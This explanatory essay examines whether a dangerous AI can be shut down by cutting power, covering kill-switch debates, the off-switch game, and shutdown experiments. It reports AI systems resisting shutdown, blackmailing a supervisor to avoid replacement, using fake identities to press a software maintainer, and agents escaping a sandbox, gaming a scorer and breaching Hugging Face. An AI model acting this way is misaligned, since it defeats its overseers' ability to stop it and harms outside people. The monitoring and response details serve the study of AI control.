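# Can a dangerous AI simply be unplugged? Power, hardware and the practice of shutting AI down

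## The objection: what it claims and who has made it

Many warnings about artificial intelligence concern rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and outside their control. The most serious concern loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only with extreme effort or sacrifice, or never. A common reply is that people can always cut the power. Computers need electricity, so a dangerous system would run only until someone switched it off. This argument dates back to at least 1951, and two US presidents have voiced some version of it. The idea also appeared in bills before the US Congress in 2026 as a "kill switch", a term for any prepared means of stopping an AI system quickly, whether by software, network, power or chip.

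The argument for unplugging a dangerous AI is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. An AI system is software, and software does nothing unless a processor runs it. The processor needs constant electricity, and people own and run the power plants, cables and breakers that supply it. However clever the program is, it cannot run without power. Cutting the power also requires little understanding of the system. The people doing it do not need to know how the system reached its decisions or whether it has anything like goals, and they do not need to repair it. Most other ways of making AI safe require some of that knowledge, and researchers have only part of it.

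### What there is to unplug

The first problem with "unplug it" is what "it" refers to. A model is the trained program behind a service such as ChatGPT or Claude. Its developer trains it by adjusting a huge set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. Anyone with the file of weights and suitable chips can run the model. Even a very large weights file fits on a hard drive, and copying it leaves the original in place.

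Each running copy of a model is called an instance. A popular model runs as many instances at once, serving different users, and stopping one does not affect the rest. The instances of the most powerful models run mainly in data centers, which are buildings full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Someone who talks to such a model on a phone is exchanging messages with a data center, possibly in another country.

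An agent is a model plus a controlling program, called a harness, that connects it to tools so that it can take actions (run code, send a message, move a file) as well as answer. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explained to USA Today why the difference between model and harness matters for a shutdown. He compared the model to an actor and the harness to the stage and the script. If one company's model becomes unreachable, the harness can switch to a second company's model, then a third, then a Chinese one. A harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code and can sit almost anywhere, so Nguyen concluded that the only guaranteed kill switch is to shut down the whole internet. That step seems neither necessary nor sufficient. Cutting off every capable model would be enough, because a harness does nothing without one, and a harness and a model on the same computer could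 keep working without the internet.

"The AI" can mean one agent, all the instances of one model, everything that one company runs, or the whole industry, and each would have to be shut down differently. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, told the news agency AFP, in an explainer that NDTV ran as *Can We Shut Down AI?*, that whoever deployed an agent can easily stop it by denying it the computing power it needs. He said it would be harder to stop an AI system that spreads a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, because people would have to interrupt every copy at the same time, device by device. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, similarly thinks an emergency shutdown is possible in theory and in practice for a centralized system wholly under its operator's control, but much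 harder once people have given AI programs permission to act on other software and machines. Nobody can switch off the whole industry, since no single person controls AI as a whole, as Thierry Poibeau of the French research agency CNRS told AFP.

### Five conditions

For a power cut to end the danger, five things must all hold.

1. People notice in time. Somebody has to see that the system is doing harm, or is about to, while a shutdown can still prevent the worst of it.
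2. Those with authority are willing. The person who sees the problem is often not the person who may stop the machines, and the second person has customers, superiors and rivals to think about.
3. They can cut the power. Data centers have batteries and generators so that they keep running when the public grid fails, which means that a shutdown has to deal with more than one source of electricity.
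4. Nothing that matters runs elsewhere. A copy in another building, under another owner or in another country survives a local cut.
5. The cost is bearable. The same machines may also be serving hospitals, banks and public offices.

The word "matters" in the fourth condition supports the view that unplugging would work. A leftover copy on a few slow computers may be too weak to do much harm, so a shutdown that removes most of a system's computing power could be enough.

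However, a shutdown works only if all five conditions hold. If, for illustration, each had a 90 percent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all five held would be about 59 percent. In reality the conditions affect one another. Early notice makes the later ones easier to meet, because there are fewer copies to find and fewer services to interrupt. If a shutdown would be very disruptive, the people in charge are less willing to order it, and the system has time to spread while they hesitate. An estimate for one condition is therefore a poor guide to the chance that all five hold.

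### From Turing to Tyson

The British mathematician Alan Turing mentioned the power switch in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that BBC Radio broadcast on 15 May 1951 (Turing, 1951). He mainly argued that one could reasonably describe digital computers as brains, or at least that suitable programs might one day make them so. Near the end he discussed why people dislike the idea. A thinking machine might think better than its makers, and even if they kept it subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. Turing granted the switch for the sake of argument, as part of a warning, and still found the prospect unpleasant, although people sometimes cite the line as the first statement of the objection. A computer was then a single installation with a single owner, so the third and fourth conditions were more or less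 met already.

Nine years later the American mathematician Norbert Wiener raised a doubt about the first condition. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) discusses programs that played checkers and learned from their own games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener argued that such a machine works faster than people can follow, so "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. An operator who has a working switch but no timely information is similarly unable to act. Wiener did not question the switch itself, but he thought that having one was not enough. His argument requires the machine to be fast, but not malicious or more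 intelligent than a human.

Barack Obama gave the reply its most quotable form in a *Wired* interview that appeared online on 12 October 2016, according to MIT News. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, reproduced the exchange. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, said that general AI would need a dozen or two breakthroughs, and that people could watch for them. Obama answered that you just need "somebody close to the power cord", laughed, and added that this person should pull it right when they see it about to happen. He was joking, though he spoke seriously in the same conversation about hostile people using AI to break into computer systems. The joke still depends on Ito's premise, which Wiener had doubted, that the dangerous moment will be visible as it approaches.

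In a keynote at a technology conference, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson accepted the need for some checks on AI but dismissed the idea of AI overlords, according to InformationWeek's *DOS Won't Hunt*. His position later shifted, and he called for a treaty to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, as TechRadar reported. Such a treaty would prevent a system from being built, and pursuing one makes most sense for someone who thinks that stopping the system afterwards might fail.

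### The reply in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and gained unauthorized access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. In September, several researchers at Anthropic, another leading developer, warned that rogue AI could destroy humanity. President Donald Trump was not worried. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes him as saying that people would "always have something to stop them. We'll have a little gear. Boom". He was picturing a robot with a single switch. Axios pointed out that strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull.

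Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates made a narrower and more careful claim. He told NBC News that AI systems are "not yet at the point where they autonomously grab computers" and defy shutdown, and that the debate about kill switches shows how nontechnical some of its participants are. Giella (2026) reports in the *Newsweek* article *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that Gates would rather have lawmakers require monitoring. His claim is about the present, and "not yet" allows that it may stop being true. Judging how soon that could happen depends largely on the evidence about self-replication, in which an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. His preference for monitoring is more compatible with relying on the plug than it may seem, since monitoring is how people would meet the first condition.

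Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, distinguished between stopping an AI system at one site and stopping it globally. For one building or data center, he told USA Today, it "could be trivially easy" to pull a plug, cut the power or block the internet connection. On a global level, the newspaper reported, a kill switch might go as far as shutting down the internet. Vermeer thought getting someone to use the switch would be a harder problem. Shutting off a data center stops everything in it, including the work of paying customers, and exposes the company to liability and complaints. If nobody holds the company liable for leaving the switch alone, he said, it may never be rational for the company to use it. Vermeer therefore grants the third condition more freely than the other experts, at least for a single site, but doubts the second.

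### The standard rebuttals

The bluntest rebuttal is *Can we just pull the plug?*, an entry in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The entry makes two separate arguments.

One argument is that companies are slow to switch off their most capable models because those models earn money. According to the entry, when developers observed models planning to steal their own weights, they did not take the models offline. They found reasons to dismiss each incident, for example that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived. Vermeer raises the same worry less accusingly. Some of the reasons may have been good, since a contrived test is weak evidence about ordinary use. There is also some newer evidence against the argument. Axios reports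 that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began requiring responders to pause a suspicious agent unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. But pausing one agent costs a company far less than withdrawing a product.

The other argument is about the machine. A smarter-than-human AI would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until it could escape. By the time its operators noticed, it might be running in a hostile state's data center, as smaller copies on stolen computers, or on machines that people would refuse to turn off. Here *If Anyone Builds It* denies the first and fourth conditions, and in the last example the fifth as well, without disputing that a chip stops when it loses power.

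A more general answer starts with what makes any system hard to switch off, whether a computer network, a bank or an invasive species. Writers on AI safety point to six such properties, each of which affects particular conditions.

| Property | What it means | Conditions at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power faster than people can react | Notice in time |
| Imperceptibility | Its growing power, or the harm it tends toward, stays out of sight | Notice in time |
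| Robustness | It has backups and spare parts, so no single failure stops it | Ability to cut the power; nothing elsewhere |
| Dependence | Other valuable things rest on it and would fail with it | Willingness; bearable cost |
| Defence | It can resist or deter a shutdown, through weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection | Willingness; ability to cut the power |
| Expansionism | It copies itself, spreads or grows | Nothing elsewhere |

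A system may need only one of the six, if it has enough of it, and some of them don't require a cunning machine. Engineers deliberately make computer systems robust because customers do not tolerate outages, and a good design already allows for someone disconnecting the wrong cable. Companies that compete for users welcome their dependence. Papernot expects that as institutions build AI into more of their work, cutting off computing power will become harder to use as a kill switch, because it would also halt legitimate functions. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, told AFP that talk of kill switches can feed a misleading fear of machines with a will of their own, and that people's growing dependence on them is the more concrete risk. He would agree with the book on little else, but that dependence is also a reason AI may be hard to unplug.

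The two sides disagree largely because they have different machines in mind. Gates was describing the systems of 2026, Obama imagined a system whose arrival people could watch, and Trump imagined a robot. Their confidence is reasonable for a system of limited ability that runs in its owner's data center. The supplement assumes an adversary that knows its own weaknesses, and ours, better than we do. Accepting that assumption means accepting most of the conclusion, since such a system would by definition have anticipated being unplugged. But the arguments about reluctant companies, robustness and dependence do not require it, and robustness and dependence can make even ordinary software painful to turn off.

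OpenAI's agents fit neither picture well. They got past the controls around them and into another company's systems, which a machine that simply waits to be unplugged would not do, but they were still far short of the superintelligence in the book. The six properties also leave open whether a system would try to avoid a shutdown, because they describe only how hard it would be to stop, and a system can be very hard to stop without trying to keep itself running.

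## Would an AI system resist being switched off?

A machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown without being afraid. Suppose a robot's job is to fetch coffee, and it picks the actions most likely to get the coffee delivered. If somebody switches it off on the way to the kitchen, the coffee won't arrive, so staying on is part of doing the job. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of its authors.

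The coffee example would work with almost any other job. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", including one to protect themselves. Staying on is what philosophers call an instrumental goal, one that is useful for reaching some other goal. Omohundro defined drives as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves room for exceptions.

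The argument assumes a system that pursues a goal over time. A program that labels photographs has no plan that a shutdown could interrupt, and a chatbot that answers one question has little to gain from running longer. The argument applies better to an agent working on a task that takes hours. The system must also recognize that people can stop it, that stopping would leave the task unfinished, and that it could act to prevent being stopped.

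Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that even then the argument has a gap. A system may have many goals, and staying on can help with one while working against another. A coffee robot that also cares about people's wishes has a reason to stop when someone tells it to. The gap matters most when resisting shutdown would lead to catastrophe, because a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals that a system might have. To conclude that a system would still resist, one has to assume that it gives human welfare little or no weight. Omohundro's "unless" leaves room for this reply. It is still disputed whether training can reliably give a system goals that outweigh its reasons to stay on.

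### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the problem as a simple game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action and moves first. It can take the action immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is good for the human, but it is uncertain how good the action would be for her.

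Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the action is worth +10 to her and a 10 percent chance that it is worth −20. If the human always judges correctly, the three choices have these expected values:

- acting at once: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7
- switching off: 0
- waiting for her decision: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The robot does best to wait because the human stops the action in exactly the cases where it would do harm. The robot lets her keep the switch because her decision gives it information it lacks.

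People make mistakes, though, so suppose the human decides wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She lets a good action through with probability 1 − e, which contributes 9 − 9e, and a bad one with probability e, which subtracts 2e. Waiting is then worth 9 − 11e, which is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 18 percent. If the robot estimates that she errs more often than that, its expected payoff is higher if it ignores her.

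Confidence has a similar effect. If the robot is 99 percent sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the robot prefers to bypass the human if she errs more than about 2 percent of the time. If the robot is completely certain, waiting gains nothing even when her judgment is perfect, and it is worse than acting if she might err at all. The robot in this example overrides the human for her own good, not out of hostility, and sometimes that is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a big red off switch.

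The pattern holds beyond these illustrative numbers. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the result to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. The pattern is a problem for anyone who hopes to build very capable systems, because a system with better judgment than its operator has less reason to wait for her decision. A system that overestimated its own judgment would behave the same way. The game also assumes that the robot is trying to do what is good for the human. A robot with an unrelated goal would learn nothing useful from her decision and would have no reason to leave her the switch.

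Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, proved a more pessimistic theorem in 2024. Under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it could do with the button unpressed to what would happen after a press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Thorstad doubts that this describes an agent that someone has just asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told. A request to shut down is also evidence that people think something is going badly wrong. These considerations would not sway an agent that cared little about human wishes, but Thorstad replies that the premise that an agent would care so little needs its own argument, which the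 theorem does not provide.

Thornley and others have also tried to train away the incentive to resist shutdown. They reward simple software agents for doing well in whatever time they have and for showing no preference between a short run and a long one. In small grid worlds where the agents collect coins, the method works almost perfectly by the researchers' own measures. Thorstad objects that agents trained this way will sometimes give up useful work. If an agent could run for either two steps or five, and could collect far more coins in five, it would still choose between them at random.

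### What happened when researchers tried it

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, looked for shutdown resistance in 13 existing models. They gave each model a list of math problems to fetch one at a time. Partway through, the model received a message that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 percent of trials.

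These models had instructions to finish a task and no instruction to allow a shutdown. When the researchers added one, resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Resistance in Grok 4 was still 67 percent when they told it to allow the shutdown even if the task suffered, and fell to 2 percent when they told it that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

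Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that the instructions were to blame. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), they ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 trials for each version of the instructions. They counted the model as compliant only if it went straight on to the step that triggered the shutdown. It did so in 7 percent of trials with the original instructions, 84 percent when warned in advance that it must comply, and 100 percent when told that shutdown came before everything else and how to comply. The 7 percent makes Gemini look worse than it was, because trying to hand in its answers early also counted as a failure.

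Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied 100 percent of the time when Rajamanoharan and Nanda told it that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, a threat that should have triggered any survival instinct. The same clear instructions also stopped o3 and o4-mini from resisting. When the shutdown came after the math was finished, all three models complied every time, even under the original instructions. Gemini's written reasoning suggested that it often mistook the shutdown message for part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the setup reveals little about self-preservation and more about accidents in which a model does harm because nobody told it what to prioritize.

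Palisade's researchers largely agree about the cause. They say they claimed only that the models resisted shutdown in order to finish the task, not that the models wanted to survive. But critics commenting on the DeepMind post pointed out that this is the coffee argument. A system could be dangerous without any lasting wish to live if it works out afresh in each task that a shutdown would get in the way. A co-author of the post replied that the difference matters a great deal in practice, because if a goal came from an instruction, people can overrule it with another instruction. The 2025 evidence mostly supports this reply, although Grok 4 needed very forceful wording, and nobody can write a clear instruction for every situation an agent may meet.

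Newer models do better, at least when they can check who is asking. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of agents working on software tasks, cut each off partway through, inserted a request to stop, and observed what the model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which showed whether it came from the trusted operator. They tested seven models in 63,000 trials and counted a reply as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or carried on working. The overall non-compliance rate was 0.8 percent on a set of software bugs, 3.6 percent on a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4 percent on recordings of real developers working with a coding agent.

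In smaller runs, they removed the signature check, so that the request arrived as plain text from nobody in particular. They also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the agents had to read, where the right response was to keep working. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2:

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
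|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The last two columns show a dilemma unrelated to survival. An agent that obeys every stop message is easy for a stranger to sabotage, but one that distrusts such messages may ignore its own operator. Qwen never obeyed a fake request, but without the signature check it ignored nearly half of the real ones. In most of the non-compliant replies without the check, the model kept working without objecting.

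In the recordings of real developers, 61 percent of the non-compliant replies came after the check had confirmed that the request was authorized. Some of the non-compliance seems clumsy rather than defiant, since in nearly a fifth of the non-compliant replies from these recordings the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. In other cases the model put the task first. After a warning that it had used 95 percent of its budget and must stop, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

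Biyani and colleagues did not repeat Palisade's experiment. Their agents received a shutdown request and had no shutdown mechanism to tamper with, so the low rate for Grok 4.6 does not prove that xAI fixed what Palisade saw in Grok 4. The tests also cover only goals that came with the task, not goals a model might have picked up in training. An agent that persuaded its operator never to request a shutdown would also get a perfect score.

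The failures in these tests matter less to someone who plans to cut the power. The researchers asked each model to stop or let it carry out the step that would stop it, while a breaker in another room does not require the model's cooperation. Resistance is still a problem if the system can reach the switch, act before anyone uses it, or influence the person who holds it. Engineers can keep the switch outside the system's control, but they have less control over the person.

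### Persuading the people at the switch

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tested this kind of persuasion in 2002 with what he called the AI-box experiment. He played an AI confined to a box, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could let it out. They talked by text for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper could win by refusing. The first two gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, and Yudkowsky never published a study, so nobody else can tell what worked or whether it would work again. The games show at most that some people who were sure they would refuse let him out anyway.

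In a 2025 Anthropic study, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models access to the emails of a fictional company. In one version, which Thorstad describes, the emails revealed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. Most of the models tested still resorted to blackmail when the researchers gave them no explicit goal and said that the replacement model had exactly the same aims. An unfinished task is therefore a less likely explanation here than in the math experiment. Explicit warnings in the instructions did not reliably prevent the blackmail.

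Still, the researchers had written the whole situation, including the secret and the deadline, and a model trained on a lot of fiction might well recognize the plot. Anthropic suspected that the behavior came from a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the setup, but could not say how much each contributed. The scenario shows that a model can use a secret to make a threat when someone leaves the secret in plain sight, but not how often an operator would face such a threat or whether the operator would give in.

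The evidence on ordinary persuasion is much better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI models and people try to change online volunteers' views on British policy questions in text chats. The volunteers did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

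Even after coaching, in which the debaters studied their own transcripts and saw what the AI would have said in their place, they trailed it by about four points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to a person's message length and writing speed. The AI normally sent about 294 words almost at once, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. Its lead seems to come mostly from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation, whether or not they are true. The volunteers were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

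The researchers also let people donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

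A trained operator is in a very different position from these volunteers, who had little at stake and no particular reason to distrust a stranger. An operator knows they are dealing with a machine, may have written orders, and can ask a colleague. Knowledge of the subject protected the volunteers only modestly. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among those who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. The limit on speed is more encouraging, because an operator's employer can impose it. An agent that may send only short, slow messages loses the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, although it would still be about as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

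The fading of the effect is less reassuring here than in politics. A campaign needs voters to remember its arguments on election day, but a system facing shutdown may only need to make the operator doubt the decision for a few minutes. Suggesting that the alarm is false, or that stopping now would corrupt a customer's data, might be enough. No study has tested this on people whose job is to shut systems down.

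The closest real case involved a person who controlled approval of code rather than an off switch. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge for AI agents 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

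The agent was trying to solve the challenge, not to avoid a shutdown, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the usual safeguards, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete legitimately. AISI is also unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. It has asked the evaluation group METR for an independent review, but the public account so far comes mainly from AISI, which declined interview requests from Scientific American. Even so, the agent put pressure on a real person who had a duty to refuse and did not know that an experiment was under way. Neither the blackmail scenario nor the persuasion study had a target like that.

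The maintainer's refusal is encouraging for anyone who would rely on a person to shut an AI system down. He judged the code itself, as a trained operator should, and the number of apparent people vouching for it did not sway him. But this was one refusal by one person, and AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The maintainer could also inspect the code himself, whereas an operator deciding whether an alarm is real may have little to go on except logs and explanations that the suspect system wrote.

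## Noticing an emergency and deciding to shut down

Judging an alarm is only one step in shutting down an AI system. Somebody first has to detect that something is wrong and trace it to a particular system, so that staff know which one to switch off. The news then has to reach someone with the authority to stop the system, and staff have to carry out the order.

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a good case for following this chain, because Hugging Face and OpenAI both published timelines and OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' transcripts.

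### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program through a known weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. The agents ran in isolated environments called sandboxes, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and later found they could reach the internet through it.

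Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' heavy use crashed the package store, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the store, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, but the agents were on the internet again just after midnight.

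| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI investigates an alert and lets the test continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds the package store compromised, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first confidential data from Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last attacker action that Hugging Face could recover |
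| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool at OpenAI raises an alert about the package store |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
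| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work using the main model family |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version of the model running and shuts it down |

Hugging Face noticed the attack fairly quickly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so detection took five days at most. But eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that the company could not say which model was behind the attack, or whether it was an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. If it was, no single company could have switched it off everywhere.

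OpenAI could have shut the agents down but did not know that it needed to. Its alert came eight days after the agents first took data from Hugging Face, and was for a separate set of actions, attacks by agents on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already canceled two of them while responding to the breach. It therefore took nine days from the first theft, and four from Hugging Face's public disclosure, to trace the breach to OpenAI's agents.

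After the alert on 19 July, another 5 hours and 34 minutes passed before the first attempt to stop the runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, took full control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. The last known version of the research model was still running ten days after the alert.

OpenAI didn't stop anything until six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Nobody there had shut down the attacking agents because nobody knew about them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be looking for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked so that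 they could fool it. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but METR does not know why those runs ended.

METR examined the agents' behavior only up to 13 July, and OpenAI's response was outside the scope of its review. So the account of who knew what, and when, comes mostly from OpenAI, although the company had little reason to invent such an unflattering timeline. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

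### The 30-minute rule

Automated monitors at OpenAI now read its models' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a flag. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If responders cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page.

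If both targets hold, a serious alert leads to a pause in about an hour, compared with more than five and a half hours on 19 July. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the rule covers tests and reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. OpenAI later extended the rule to all uses of its newer Astra model with tools. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power the monitored work needs.

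OpenAI says the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim is easier to make in hindsight, but a day would have been enough time for the team, which later needed less than six hours.

The rule might not have helped on 27 June, though. The responders that day knew which test was responsible and roughly what the agents were doing, and still thought the test could continue. A deadline forces a decision when people don't know what they are looking at, but it does less when they know and think it is harmless, unless the company has also told them which behavior always requires a stop. OpenAI says it is now writing a list of such behaviors, along with clearer rules on who may order a pause.

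### How likely does the danger have to be?

Responders will rarely be certain, so they need to know roughly how much doubt is acceptable. They can estimate this by comparing expected losses. Let p be the probability that the danger is real and L the loss if it is real and nobody acts. A shutdown prevents a share r of that loss but causes a loss C whether or not the alarm was justified.

- If nobody acts, the expected loss is p × L.
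- After a shutdown, it is C + p × (1 − r) × L.

The second figure is smaller than the first when p × r × L is greater than C. Dividing both sides by r × L gives C / (r × L), the value of p above which to shut down.

Suppose a shutdown would cost $5 billion and avert half of a $2 trillion disaster. The threshold is then 5 / (0.5 × 2,000), or 0.5 percent. Someone who accepted those figures should give the order even if they were 99 percent sure that the alarm was false. The amounts are only illustrative, and the true cost of a shutdown depends on how many other services rely on the machines. The threshold moves a great deal with the inputs:

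| Situation | C | L | r | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $5 billion | $2 trillion | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Same danger, but copies have spread | $5 billion | $2 trillion | 0.05 | 5% |
| Much smaller danger | $5 billion | $20 billion | 0.5 | 50% |
| Pausing a single test | $1 million | $1 billion | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The second row shows how waiting for better evidence can also raise the standard of evidence needed. If the system is spreading, a shutdown prevents less harm with each passing hour, so people need stronger evidence to justify it.

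Waiting can still be the better choice. If p is 2 percent in the first row, shutting down immediately has an expected net benefit of 0.02 × 0.5 × $2 trillion − $5 billion, or $15 billion. Now suppose that after one more day people would know for certain whether the danger was real, and would shut the AI down only if it was. Waiting is then worth about $18 billion if a shutdown at that point could still avert 45 percent of the loss, but only about $12 billion if it could avert 30 percent. The two options are equally good at about 38 percent.

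At Hugging Face, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running commands on one server to having administrator access across several clusters of machines. A day is a long time to wait for certainty about a system that fast. A short pause avoids much of the dilemma, because people can investigate while the system is stopped and restart it if they find nothing. The fourth row suggests why a 30-minute limit makes sense for a test that can be interrupted with little loss.

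The formula breaks down at the extremes. If L is the end of humanity and someone gives it a nearly infinite value, any probability above zero justifies shutting down any AI system, including one that has done nothing unusual. The formula also treats r as known, though people may have only a vague idea of how many copies exist. It is more useful for showing which estimates matter than for settling an argument between people who disagree about them.

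### Why people wait anyway

At a threshold of 0.5 percent, 199 out of 200 shutdowns would be false alarms. In the example, 200 shutdowns would cost $1 trillion and avert $1 trillion of damage, so the policy would break even. But everyone would see the 199 needless interruptions, and there would be little evidence of the disaster that was averted. An official who followed the rule would probably lose their job long before a real emergency occurred.

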